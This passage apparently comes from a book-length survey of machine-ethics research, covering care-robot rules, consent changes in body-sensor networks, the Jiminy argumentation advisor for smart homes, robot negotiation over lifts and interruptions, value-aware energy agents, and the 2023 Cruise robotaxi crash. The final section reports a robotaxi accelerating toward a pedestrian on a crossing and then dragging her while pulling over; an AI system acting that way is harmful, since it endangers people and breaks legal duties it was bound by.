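Another rule seems to contain a simple mistake. If a patient values privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to leave the door open. But under the published rule, it should also do nothing if it has not asked permission. Taken literally, this rule lets the robot ask only if it has already asked, so the session never starts, and a robot that did nothing would pass a test based on the rule.

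The 750 tests used simulated conditions, so the robot never had to detect whether a real person was tired or in pain. The researchers also ran the exercise rule on a humanoid robot called ARI, which chose the right response for the conditions they set up. That prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it couldn't enforce the ALMI robot's one-minute ban.

### Consent that changes halfway through a task

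Neither version of the ALMI fall rule covers a user who refuses help and changes her mind thirty seconds later. Calinescu and colleagues recognise the general difficulty that people may renew their consent every few days or weeks, while a robot makes several decisions a second and has to determine whether the consent still holds.

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. The patient can consent to full or partial tracking and switch between them at any time.

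Suppose a patient who has agreed to full tracking goes for a walk. One rule requires outdoor monitoring to be under way within 300 seconds of the system starting it. Two minutes into the walk, the patient switches to partial tracking. Another rule now forbids outdoor monitoring, so the system must both continue monitoring and stop. The rules did not conflict when the walk began, and would not have conflicted if the patient had switched before leaving home.

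LEGOS-SLEEC classes this as a situational conflict, which arises only in certain circumstances. A rule has a vacuous conflict if triggering it always breaks some rule. Testers would probably notice a vacuous conflict the first time they triggered the rule, but they could run a system with a situational conflict for months before anyone changed their consent at the wrong moment.

To resolve the conflict, Silva Junior and colleagues brought together two experts in software requirements and the engineer of the sensor system. The obvious solution was to turn off the sensors, but the engineer objected that this would defeat the system's main purpose. The three agreed to keep the sensors running, anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them. They then removed the rule that forbade outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

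This change makes the rules consistent by deleting the one that carried out the patient's decision. The patient asked for less tracking, but the system still tracks them just as much and only removes their name from the data. Anonymising the data may also defeat the system's purpose, because someone has to know whose heart is failing to send help.

Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish hard ethics, which covers non-negotiable requirements such as safety, from soft ethics, where stakeholders can make trade-offs. They class privacy and autonomy as soft. But they also class the consent requirement as partly legal and list healthcare and data-protection regulations as a source for it. If the law requires the system to stop collecting data when a patient withdraws consent, the three participants, none of whom was a patient, had no authority to trade that requirement away.

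## A smart home answering to its maker, its residents and the law

A smart home may have to act within minutes, too quickly for its manufacturer, its residents and a lawyer to meet and discuss a conflict. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, propose a software component for such cases, named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. Each stakeholder supplies a set of norms in advance. When any of these norms applies, the software builds arguments from them and looks for a recommendation that can be defended against the opposing arguments.

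The stakeholders' norms often agree. If a hospital's sensors detect ordinary smoke and every stakeholder's norms favour sounding the fire alarm, the Jiminy recommends sounding it.

### Marijuana in a teenager's room

The idea began with a harder case. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagined a family home with indoor cameras and air sensors. One day the house detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where the drug is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Five arguments bear on the choice:

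- **Parents:** Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, and parents should hear about bad behaviour. Once they know, the house should not call the police.
- **Manufacturer:** We should do good to our customers, so we should not report them unless the law requires it.
- **Law:** A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should alert the police.
- **Teenager:** Smoking for a medical purpose is not illegal.
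- **Sensors:** This smoking is recreational.

In formal argumentation, a branch of logic for reasoning about disagreements, an argument is a chain of facts and norms that leads to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of the steps towards it. The software looks for sets of arguments that a person could hold together. No argument in such a set attacks another in the set, and if an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. If no more arguments can be added without breaking these conditions, logicians call the set a preferred extension, and this section calls it a position.

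The marijuana case has two possible positions. One includes the law's argument and leads to a call to the police, while the other includes the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments and does not involve the police. Both include the sensors' argument, which defeats the teenager's. If the smoking had been medical, the teenager's argument would have stood and defeated the law's. Only the parents' position would then have been left, so no one would have had to rank the stakeholders.

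Since the smoking is recreational, Liao and colleagues rank six values to break the tie, with legality first and responsibility second. They then compare the positions using what they call the democratic principle. One position is at least as good as another if, for every value that supports the other, it has a supporting value that ranks at least as high. Only legality and health support the police position, while five values support the parents' position, but the number of values makes no difference, despite the principle's name. The house calls the police because legality ranks highest. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would tell only the parents.

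### Six norms for a smart speaker

The 2023 paper drops the fixed ranking because stakeholders may never agree on one. Its main example is a smart speaker that listens in a home and has detected signs of a danger that could kill many people. Three stakeholders each supply two norms.

| Stakeholder | Norm |
|---|---|
| Law | A manufacturer's device should comply with the law. |
| Law | A company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation. |
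| User | A device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy. |
| User | A device with information about a grave danger to society should report it to the authorities. |
| Manufacturer | A device that detects such a danger should collect data without users' explicit permission. |
| Manufacturer | A company registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. |

Five of these norms impose duties. The manufacturer's norm about registration is a constitutive norm, which defines what counts as what. Liao and colleagues also allow permissive norms, which grant exceptions and override duties.

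They also list which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy conflicts with collecting data without permission and, more surprisingly, with complying with the law. Complying with the GDPR also conflicts with collecting data without permission. In each of these pairs, the two arguments attack each other. Privacy also attacks reporting, and collecting data without permission attacks complying with the law, but these two attacks go only one way.

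Taken separately, the law's norms support compliance, the manufacturer's support collecting data, and the user's support privacy. The user also has a norm in favor of reporting, but it conflicts with the privacy norm, which prevails because the reporting norm can't attack it in return. These three conclusions conflict with one another, so the Jiminy begins its three steps.

### Arguments, pooled norms and a priority rule

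It begins by putting all the arguments together to see whether they already settle the matter. This leaves two positions, one in which the speaker can collect data without permission and report the danger, and another in which it can protect privacy. Neither includes the argument for complying with the law, because the manufacturer's argument attacks it, and the only argument that could remove the manufacturer's at this stage is the one for privacy, which also conflicts with legal compliance.

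Next, the Jiminy pools the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's registration counts as doing business legally in Norway, and by the law's norm such a company must comply with the GDPR. Neither stakeholder's norms could produce this argument alone. It attacks the case for collecting data without permission, which brings legal compliance back. In this example, though, pooling makes things worse, because there are now three positions instead of two:

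- comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the danger;
- collect data without permission, and report the danger;
- protect privacy, and comply with the GDPR.

The Jiminy applies rules about whose view prevails only at this stage. If the speaker collects user data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer. If the speaker has found a danger, the law takes priority over the user; otherwise, the user takes priority. These rules cancel the attacks on the law's arguments and reverse the manufacturer's attack on legal compliance. One position is left, so the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger.

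A single change to the norms can make the priority rules unnecessary. Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission for companies doing business legally in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Pooling then yields one position, which is to comply with the law and report the danger. Adding the permission while keeping the GDPR norm also yields one position, the same one that the priority rules selected.

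This works because the permission removes both the argument for privacy and the argument for collecting data without permission. It is hard to see why it should remove the second, since a company that needn't protect privacy would seem freer to collect data. If the permission removed only the privacy argument, the speaker in the version without the GDPR norm would collect data without permission and report the danger.

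### A recommendation that depends on one line

The final recommendation in the main example is also odd in that the speaker complies with a data-protection regulation but doesn't protect its user's privacy. This happens because a line in the model makes privacy and legal compliance contradict each other.

Neither of the law's two norms is about reporting dangers. The duty to report comes from the user, and it stands only because the law's argument defeats the user's own argument for privacy. If we delete the supposed contradiction and keep everything else, including the priority rules, the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR, protects privacy, and does not report a danger to many lives.

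The contradiction also has a strange effect when there is no danger. The user then takes priority over the law, so the speaker protects privacy and follows the GDPR, but the Jiminy rejects the norm that the device should comply with the law.

Liao and colleagues say they are trying to build a system in which stakeholders can specify and discuss their recommendations, not to solve the speaker's dilemma. A reader can trace the fault to one line, which is an advantage over a neural network. But as with the drone and the missile, stakeholders could approve all six norms and still be surprised by the verdict.

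### Who writes the priority rule

In the speaker example, whoever wrote the rule "if there is a danger, the law prevails over the user" decided the case. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied such rules and say only that where the rules come from depends on the field of use. In 2018, they expected certification authorities to set the order of values when approving a product for sale. They thought users could set the order themselves for a system that can't do much damage. A smart home that can call the police doesn't fit easily into either group.

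The 2023 design limits how far a stakeholder can favour its own interests. A manufacturer can't gain priority merely by describing the situation in a way that others dispute. The stakeholders may also agree to stop at the first step that resolves the dilemma, so the priority rules apply only when nothing else works. But the order in which people write their norms could still matter. The 2018 paper points out that a user who writes last, after seeing everyone else's norms, may have an unfair advantage.

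The Jiminy can explain its recommendations by tracing the attacks between arguments backwards. It could show the household that the speaker didn't protect privacy because the law's argument defeated that option, and that a priority rule protected the law's argument. The explanation stops there because nothing in the system justifies the priority rule.

Several positions may remain even after the last step. Liao and colleagues mention leaving the device unconstrained as one option, so it may get no advice in the cases where people disagree most. They also consider letting users switch the Jiminy off, which a household planning something dangerous would have reason to do.

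### Guests, neighbours and other people without norms

The speaker example treats "the user" as one stakeholder, although a home may contain a couple who disagree, a lodger, and a guest who never agreed to any recording. If nobody writes norms for the guest, the software can't build the guest's argument. The user's privacy norm may not cover the guest, because it protects the device's users. The people in danger outside the home also have no norms of their own, and they count only because the user happened to include a duty to report.

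The marijuana example is slightly better because it includes an argument from the teenager. But that argument is part of the family's norms, alongside the parents' arguments, and a family that wrote its norms without asking the children would leave it out.

So far, the evidence for the Jiminy consists of worked examples and proofs, including a proof that a surviving position never contains contradictory duties. Liao and colleagues haven't reported a working device or a test with real households, manufacturers or regulators, so nobody knows whether they could write usable norms or would accept the recommendations. Speed may also be a problem, since the number of candidate positions can grow exponentially from one step to the next. For urgent decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest step and using the best recommendation available at the deadline.

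*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses the design in connection with a method for getting learning agents to follow norms, and suggests that argumentation may make an agent's decisions easier to explain.

### A drone over a marsh

A family's norms may be out of date by the time the house applies them. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, criticize the Jiminy for relying on rules that people fixed beforehand, and the SLEEC rules for care robots on similar grounds. They want machines to negotiate between people's preferences while running.

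One example is a drone that monitors the environment. As it flies, it can change its route, its sensors and how much data it collects. More frequent flights give better data, but they disturb wildlife and intrude on people who live nearby.

Autili and colleagues use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics (what law and safety require) and soft ethics (the choices left among lawful actions), as did the researchers who revised the body-sensor rules. Airspace rules might close a route over an airport, and negotiation could not reopen it. But if the drone may lawfully fly over a marsh once or four times a day, choosing between collecting better data and disturbing the birds less is a matter of soft ethics.

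The boundary is less clear in practice. Autili and colleagues put the trade-off between data quality and privacy on the soft side, but data-protection law may apply once a camera can identify people in their gardens, and the law may also protect nesting birds. A designer who treated either matter as entirely soft would let the drone bargain over something the law had already settled.

Within soft ethics, Autili and colleagues identify a problem they call ethical uncertainty, which has three sources:

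- Designers can't observe everything that stakeholders expect before the system is in use.
- Expectations depend on circumstances. A flight that bothers nobody in winter may be unacceptable in the breeding season or during a village festival.
- People interpret the same requirement differently, even when someone has written it down.

The perfect-sensor test from the dam helps separate these. Better surveys and monitoring would reduce the first two kinds of uncertainty but wouldn't remove the third. Suppose the drone's instructions are to avoid "unnecessary" disturbance, and everyone knows that one more flight will make forty birds take off. A biologist who needs the data and a birdwatcher may still disagree about whether the flight is necessary.

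Autili and colleagues therefore want designers to specify how a system should collect, update and negotiate preferences, but not what those preferences should be. The question of who writes the priority rule still arises in another form, because somebody has to decide in advance who takes part in the negotiation, who represents people who can't or don't, and what happens if it fails. Autili and colleagues recognise that choosing the participants is an ethical matter but leave it as a research question. They count conservation agencies among the stakeholders, and these agencies might represent the birds.

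The paper is a research agenda and reports no built system or experiment. Autili and colleagues write that it "does not propose a concrete solution", but they plan to build and test one later.

### Two wheelchairs and one lift

Some of the same researchers have built software for a simpler kind of ethical negotiation, in which two robots negotiate for a resource that only one can use at a time (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026, *RobEthiChor*). Each robot acts for a person, who uses an app to rate how willing they are to give way to people in various conditions.

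In their example, robots are taking two airport passengers to their gates by wheelchair, and the lift holds only one wheelchair. Alice has injured her leg. Bob is elderly, and his flight is about to board. The robots take turns making offers and reveal as little about their passengers as they can:

1. Bob's robot asks to go first because Bob is elderly. Alice's profile gives this 2 points but gives her own needs 4, so her robot refuses.
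2. Alice's robot asks to go first because of her injury. Bob's robot has learned that his gate has changed, and refuses.
3. Bob's robot adds that he may miss his flight. Alice's profile gives a lot of weight to emergencies, so her robot accepts and Bob takes the lift.

The same two people can get a different result elsewhere. When their robots meet in a narrow hospital corridor, Alice goes first because Bob's profile for hospitals favours injured people.

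Memon and colleagues tested the software on pairs of real robots. The robots reached agreement in more than 73% of the scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. When they can't agree, they fall back on a default such as first come, first served.

This shows that the negotiation works on real machines and is quick enough for a queue. But the 73% depends on the test profiles as well as the software, because two people who always put themselves first will never agree, however good the software is. An agreement between two robots also doesn't mean that Alice, left waiting for the lift, would have agreed.

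### One robot and two requests

A smart home is more like a single robot that serves several people. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to that case. A robot in a shopping centre is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy. The robot negotiates internally, judging each request by the other person's profile.

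| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| People in urgent need | 3 | 3 |

Alice's request scores 4 + 3 = 7 under her own profile and Bob's scores 2, so the robot rejects Bob's offer on her behalf. It then reveals one of Alice's conditions to Bob's side of the negotiation. If it starts with the child, Alice gets 5 points under Bob's profile against 4 for his age, so the offer succeeds and she keeps the robot without it having to reveal her urgency.

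However, the order of disclosure could matter. Suppose Bob has the robot and Alice interrupts. If the robot discloses her urgency first, she scores only 3 points to Bob's 4 under his profile. Bob has only one condition, so under the published rule the negotiation ends without agreement. If the default is first come, first served, Bob keeps the robot, even though Alice's full request would score 8 points under his own profile.

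Reichert and colleagues tested the system in simulation with ten fictional users. They worked out the correct result by hand for all 45 pairs, with each person in turn interrupting the other, and the software matched all 90 results. Each decision took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including roughly a second to start the software for the new user. Like the 750 tests of the rehabilitation robot, these tests are good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but they can't show whether real people would rank their priorities this way or accept the outcome.

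The result for a given pair never depended on who interrupted whom, but it might if both users were very considerate. The person who interrupts always makes the first offer, and if each profile favours the other person, that offer can succeed whoever makes it.

Adding up ranks also rewards people who report more conditions. Under Bob's profile, a person with a small child scores 5, but someone who claims both a health problem and an urgent need scores 6. The robot can check some claims, such as by scanning a boarding pass, but Reichert and colleagues leave deliberate cheating to future work. Designers also choose which conditions to list. Pregnancy is not on the list in the example, so a pregnant woman with no listed condition would score nothing, however generous the other person felt.

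Both negotiating systems reduce each request to a single number. In their agenda, Autili and colleagues say that negotiation should avoid this when values are incommensurable, as they think privacy and wildlife may be. Alice and Bob both want to go first, and the loser only has to wait. But the villagers and the biologists want different things from the drone, and neither system can compare an hour of privacy with a disturbed nest.

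## Households sharing electricity under different values

Among neighbours who share an electricity supply, one may want a warm house, another a low bill, and a third as little pollution as possible. In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) built software that manages a building's electricity and asks its user what to do when it can't satisfy all of the user's values. They tested it on a simulated smart grid.

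### The simulated neighbourhood

The simulated buildings share a local hydroelectric plant, and each has solar panels and a battery. A software agent in each building decides how much power to take from or give back to the local network, store in or use from the battery, and buy from or sell to the national grid. Chapter 3 of Chaput's thesis, *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, gives the building sizes, which come from consumption data for Anchorage, Alaska.

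| Building | Largest amount per action | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 2,500 Wh | 500 Wh |
| Office | 14,100 Wh | 2,500 Wh |
| School | 205,000 Wh | 10,000 Wh |

The school can draw as much in one step as 82 households, so its agent's choices matter to everyone else.

Each agent receives eleven observations. Eight are common to all the buildings, such as the hour, the power available and how equal the buildings' comfort is. The other three are private to each building: its comfort, its battery level and the money it has made or spent. Agents can't see their neighbours' private data, which protects residents' privacy but makes it harder to learn what the neighbours will do.

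The simulator includes four values:

- **Comfort:** use enough electricity to meet the residents' needs.
- **Cost:** don't spend too much on it.
- **Fairness:** make comfort more equal across the neighbourhood.
- **Environment:** avoid trading with the national grid, whose power comes from more polluting sources.

The environmental rule is crude because it discourages selling spare solar power to the national grid, even though that power might replace some electricity from a dirtier source.

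### A separate score for each value

The agents use reinforcement learning, as the simulated trolley agents did, and receive a separate reward for each value.

Chapter 6 of the thesis, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, shows that averaging an action's scores across values can hide a dilemma. Suppose three actions score (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two values. All three average 0.5, so an agent given only the average would have no basis for choosing between them. The separate scores show that somebody has to choose between a compromise and giving up one value for the other.

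In an initial training phase, the agents look for actions that a user might want. Five agents explore with different weights. One gives each value a weight of 0.25, and each of the others gives 0.9 to one value and about 0.033 to each of the other three. An agent changes an action slightly at random and keeps the change if the weighted score improves.

The small weights on the other values matter when an agent's score on its favourite value stays the same. If a change raises the scores from (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the total for the agent that favours the first value rises from 0.75 to 0.76, and the agent keeps the change. If the other weights were zero, the agent would not detect the improvement.

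During training, the software tries each action about equally often in a given situation, so that a user doesn't later have to compare a well-tested action with one that happened to do well in a few tries. It then combines the actions that the five agents found and stops learning. It doesn't use the exploration weights to choose an action for the user.

### When the software calls something a dilemma

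An action's score estimates its long-term reward, so it grows with the length of training. A raw score of 6 would mean little to a user, since 6 is good out of a possible 7 but much less good out of 11. The software therefore divides each score by the score the action would have had if it had always earned the maximum reward.

The user sets a minimum percentage for each value. Action a is acceptable in situation s if

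Qₖ(s, a) / Qₖᵐᵃˣ(s, a) ≥ tₖ for every value k,

where Qₖ is the action's score on value k, Qₖᵐᵃˣ is the highest score it could have had, and tₖ is the user's minimum. If no action passes, the software classifies the situation as a dilemma. The 2023 paper also lets users set alternatives, such as at least 60% on both environment and comfort, or 80% on environment and only 50% on comfort.

Suppose two neighbours, Nadia and Omar, have the same two options on a cold evening:

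| Option | Comfort | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Full heating | 95% | 60% |
| Lower heating | 70% | 85% |

Nadia lives with her elderly father and requires 90% for comfort but only 50% for the environment. Full heating meets both requirements, so her agent turns it on without asking. Omar requires 80% for each, and neither option meets both. The same situation is a dilemma for him but not for her, which Chapter 7 of the thesis, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, describes as an advantage.

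This is a looser meaning of "dilemma" than the one philosophers use. Omar has missed a target he set himself and may have no duty to reach. If he lowered his comfort target to 70%, the dilemma would disappear, with the same house and the same weather.

A low score can also come from poor learning. Chaput and colleagues tested the trained actions with 20 random sets of weights for the four values, each for 10,000 steps. Every set scored almost perfectly on at least one value, but all averaged around 0.2 out of 1 on the environment. The researchers acknowledge that the agents could have explored better. A user who kept getting questions about the environment couldn't tell whether the values conflicted or the software had failed to find a good action.

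Low minimums cause the opposite problem because several actions can pass. The agent then picks the one with the highest total score, which weights all four values equally even if the user does not. The thesis chapter on dilemmas therefore recommends setting the minimums too high rather than too low, since an unnecessary question does less harm than an unwanted action.

### Asking once and reusing the answer

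When the software detects a new dilemma, it first shortens the list of actions. It drops any action if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. It then removes near-duplicates, whose settings all differ by less than 3%. In the 2023 test, this reduced 45 actions to about four on average.

The user then picks one of the remaining actions and defines a context, the range of situations in which the agent should make the same choice. A context has a lower and an upper limit for each of the eleven observations. Omar might choose lower heating and apply that choice between 6 and 10 in the evening whenever the local supply is below a certain level. If a later dilemma falls within all the limits, the agent repeats his choice without asking him.

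Chaput tried to group similar dilemmas automatically. One method produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, and more than half of those groups occurred only once. Another treated almost every dilemma as new. Chaput concludes that only users can say which situations they consider alike, since a one-minute difference at 2 a.m. may not matter to them but a small drop in comfort might.

Users can set these limits only in terms of what the software observes. The 2023 paper gives the example of people who can't stand the cold and might put their well-being before ecology in winter. But the eleven observations include the hour and not the date or the temperature, so a user can't directly define a context for winter, and Nadia couldn't define one for evenings when her father is ill.

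### Forty-two questions in ten thousand steps

Researchers separately tested the learning method and the questions put to users. To test the learning method, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, compared two of their own algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, with two widely used ones, DDPG and MADDPG. They ran the algorithms on a neighbourhood of 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and on a larger one of 80 households, 19 offices and a school. The buildings' needs followed either an average day or a full year with seasons.

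In the hardest test, the reward changed twice, as if society's values had shifted. It first covered only overconsumption, then added fairness, and finally added comfort. The table gives the average score over ten runs, where 1 is the best possible.

| Needs and number of agents | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average day, 26 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Average day, 100 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
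| Full year, 26 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Full year, 100 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM ranked first each time, though DDPG did about as well on some simpler rewards. These tests are good evidence that QSOM can adapt in this simulator, but they combined the values into a single reward and so didn't involve detecting dilemmas. The later system builds on QSOM but stops learning after training, so it can't adapt in the way these tests measured. The thesis suggests retraining the agents regularly.

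To test the questions, one of the researchers acted as the user of a single agent for 10,000 steps. The minimums proved so high that no action was ever acceptable, so every step counted as a dilemma. The researcher still had to answer only 42 times, mostly in the first 50 steps. The second context the researcher defined covered about 400 later dilemmas, and the third covered about 800.

If a step is an hour, 42 questions in nearly 14 months seems bearable. But each answer can involve setting 22 limits, or up to 924 in all, and the person answering had helped design the system. The number of questions also depends on how broadly the user defines each context. A user who defined a single context for every situation would get only one question, and the agent would then do the same thing day and night. The test didn't measure how often the user would have agreed with the reused choices.

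The thesis describes three artificial users who could have helped to check this, including a "flexible ecologist" who puts the environment first as long as comfort stays above a minimum. It reports no results for them. The researchers also didn't compare their way of asking with any other, so it isn't clear whether a simpler method would have needed fewer questions or matched the user's wishes better.

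### Two homes on a cold evening

Now suppose Nadia's and Omar's homes are the only two on a local network, which has 4,000 Wh available for the next hour. Nadia's home usually takes 1,800 Wh at this time and Omar's takes 1,500 Wh. Each agent has learned from similar evenings and chooses without knowing what the other will do.

| | Usual evening | This evening |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's home | 1,800 Wh | 2,400 Wh |
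| Omar's home | 1,500 Wh | 2,100 Wh |
| Total | 3,300 Wh | 4,500 Wh |
| Available | 4,000 Wh | 4,000 Wh |

Nadia's agent takes more than usual to keep her father warm. Omar's takes 1,600 Wh for heating and stores 500 Wh, so that he won't need polluting power from the national grid later. Either choice would have been fine if the other home had used its usual amount. Together they exceed the supply by 500 Wh, so the network has to buy that amount of the polluting power Omar was trying to avoid.

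Better communication would solve this. If Omar's agent delayed charging the battery, the two homes would need exactly 4,000 Wh. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin describe a similar case in which one agent charges its battery at 3 a.m. because the network is usually quiet then, while another urgently needs power. They suggest that the agents could share such information or negotiate, as long as this respects privacy.

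But suppose the river is low the next evening and only 3,000 Wh is available. Heating both homes fully takes 4,000 Wh, even if nobody charges a battery. Nadia would rather buy the missing 1,000 Wh from the national grid, while Omar would rather turn down the heating in both homes, and they may still disagree even if they both know all the facts.

If Nadia's minimums still allow full heating, her agent takes 2,400 Wh without asking her. Omar's agent may ask him, but he can only decide what his own home does. If he cuts his use to 1,000 Wh, he is cold and the network still has to buy 400 Wh of polluting power. He would have to cut his use to 600 Wh to prevent any purchase.

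The two homes can't both be fully heated without power from the national grid, but neither agent can decide what happens in both. The agents are in the same position as the two parents who each promised a daughter the last doll in the shop. The conflict is between the neighbours as well as their agents, so it would remain even if both agents followed their users' instructions perfectly.

Asking both users might not help. The software could record that Nadia wants full heating and Omar wants to avoid the national grid, but no division of 3,000 Wh satisfies both. Omar might also have agreed to a colder house because he expected it to prevent a purchase from the grid. His agent would repeat that choice on similar evenings even if Nadia's heating meant the household had to buy electricity anyway.

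The fairness value gives the agents some incentive to take each other into account. In the earlier paper, an agent's fairness reward compares the equality of comfort across the neighbourhood with what it would be without that agent. But users can set their minimum for fairness to zero, and those who do may be the ones whose neighbours most need their consideration.

### Rules for sharing a short supply

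The neighbourhood therefore needs a rule that applies to everyone. *Fairness of Energy Distribution Mechanisms in Collective Self-Consumption Schemes* (Couraud, Robu and colleagues, 2025) explains that French energy communities already have to choose one. People have created 883 of these communities since 2021, averaging ten consumers and two producers each. At the end of each month, the community decides how much local power to credit to each member for each 15-minute period. The national grid supplies the rest, so nobody goes without electricity, but local power is cheaper.

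Couraud and colleagues compared four sharing rules. If we apply them to the 3,000 Wh available to Nadia and Omar, they give quite different results:

| Rule | Who gets the power | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | Members share it in proportion to their use | 1,800 Wh | 1,200 Wh |
| Glass-filling | Members get equal shares, and any surplus goes to those who need more | 1,500 Wh | 1,500 Wh |
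| Prioritised glass-filling | Members who have received least over the year go first | 1,400 Wh, if Omar has received less | 1,600 Wh |
| Double auction | Members with the most expensive supplier go first | 2,400 Wh, if her supplier charges more | 600 Wh |

They simulated the rules in 250 communities of 20 homes, with solar panels on 0 to 80% of homes. When 40% had panels, members saved an average of 12% on their bills. Prioritised glass-filling was best at equalising savings and protecting whoever gained least. Pro rata and the double auction were better at rewarding members for their contributions to local trading. Ordinary glass-filling was a good compromise. A community can use these results to find a rule that suits its idea of fairness, but not to decide which idea to adopt.

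The comparison leaves out fairness based on need, because Couraud and colleagues had no data on members' incomes or vulnerability. Nadia would appeal to this kind of fairness, since none of the four rules gives her more on account of her father's frailty.

Even an agreed idea of fairness can be hard to measure. Members who used little electricity saved more than heavy users in percentage terms but less in euros. The 2025 thesis *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* separates fair rewards, service, access and cost sharing. It cites work by Dynge and Cali showing that common measures of fairness in local electricity markets can misclassify results unless they are based on a clear definition of justice.

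### Who should choose the rule

Members don't always choose the sharing rule themselves. The French network operator offers the pro rata rule by default, which favours Nadia in this example. The simulator *CityLearn v3* (2026) lets its operator give members different weights for sharing scarce local power, and members are equally eligible if the operator leaves the weights blank. Equal treatment may well be a sensible default, but it is still a moral choice, and residents might never learn that a programmer made it.

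*The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) makes fairness one of the agents' shared goals. Each home's agent proposes several schedules for its appliances. The agents then look for a combination that balances the efficiency of the whole network, the average discomfort of its members and how evenly they share that discomfort.

The third goal is necessary because an average doesn't show how discomfort is shared. The average is 0.5 whether Nadia and Omar each have a discomfort of 0.5 or one has 1 and the other 0. Nikolíc and colleagues warn that people who are repeatedly worse off may leave, which could make the network less efficient for everyone. They report fairer results on two real-world datasets, with almost no extra computing or communication, and say the method can handle thousands of agents.

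Someone still has to decide how to weight the three goals. The method also treats each member's sacrifice as an amount of discomfort, which doesn't quite capture Omar's objection. He objects to the network buying polluting power, and may not mind being cold. Sharing discomfort equally could leave both homes slightly cold and still require a purchase he thinks is wrong.

*Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* (2025) describes a system in which household agents exchange time slots for using power. The system accounts for comfort, fairness and altruism. An exchange would have helped on the first evening, when Omar's battery could wait. It would have been less useful on the second, when Nadia's father needed heat immediately.

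Asking users could help more if they were asked about the shared rule instead of their own homes. Before winter, the members could decide how to divide a short supply and when the network may buy from outside. Each agent would then follow its user's preferences within those limits. Chapter 7 of the thesis says that choices with ethical consequences need wider discussion among users, other stakeholders and philosophers, and acknowledges that the designers alone chose the values in its simulations.

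A vote would settle what the network does, but the losing side might still think the rule unfair. If the members decided to put vulnerable people first, Nadia would have to tell someone about her father's health, which is the kind of disclosure the simulator is meant to avoid by hiding private data from neighbours. A doctor or the electricity supplier could confirm that her home qualifies without giving the reason, but in a community of a dozen members, the neighbours might guess.

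## Robotaxis that had to choose between stopping and moving

Most of the systems described so far ran only in simulations or laboratories, but driverless taxis already carry passengers on public roads. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drove on with a woman beneath it. In December 2025, Waymo robotaxis in the same city waited in traffic while emergency vehicles needed the road.

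### Twenty feet in seven seconds

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi, which had no passengers, also hit her, stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

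*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from separate reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times in the table are in seconds, measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and soon stops in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
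| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. The robotaxi instead accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. It could still have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she re-entered its lane, but it sent the command half a second too late.

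After the impact, the car's rules required it to stop at once and to clear the lane, and it stopped and then pulled over. The pullover was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Like the train that delays its stop until the end of the tunnel, the car was heading for a better place to stop.

### What the car had to know

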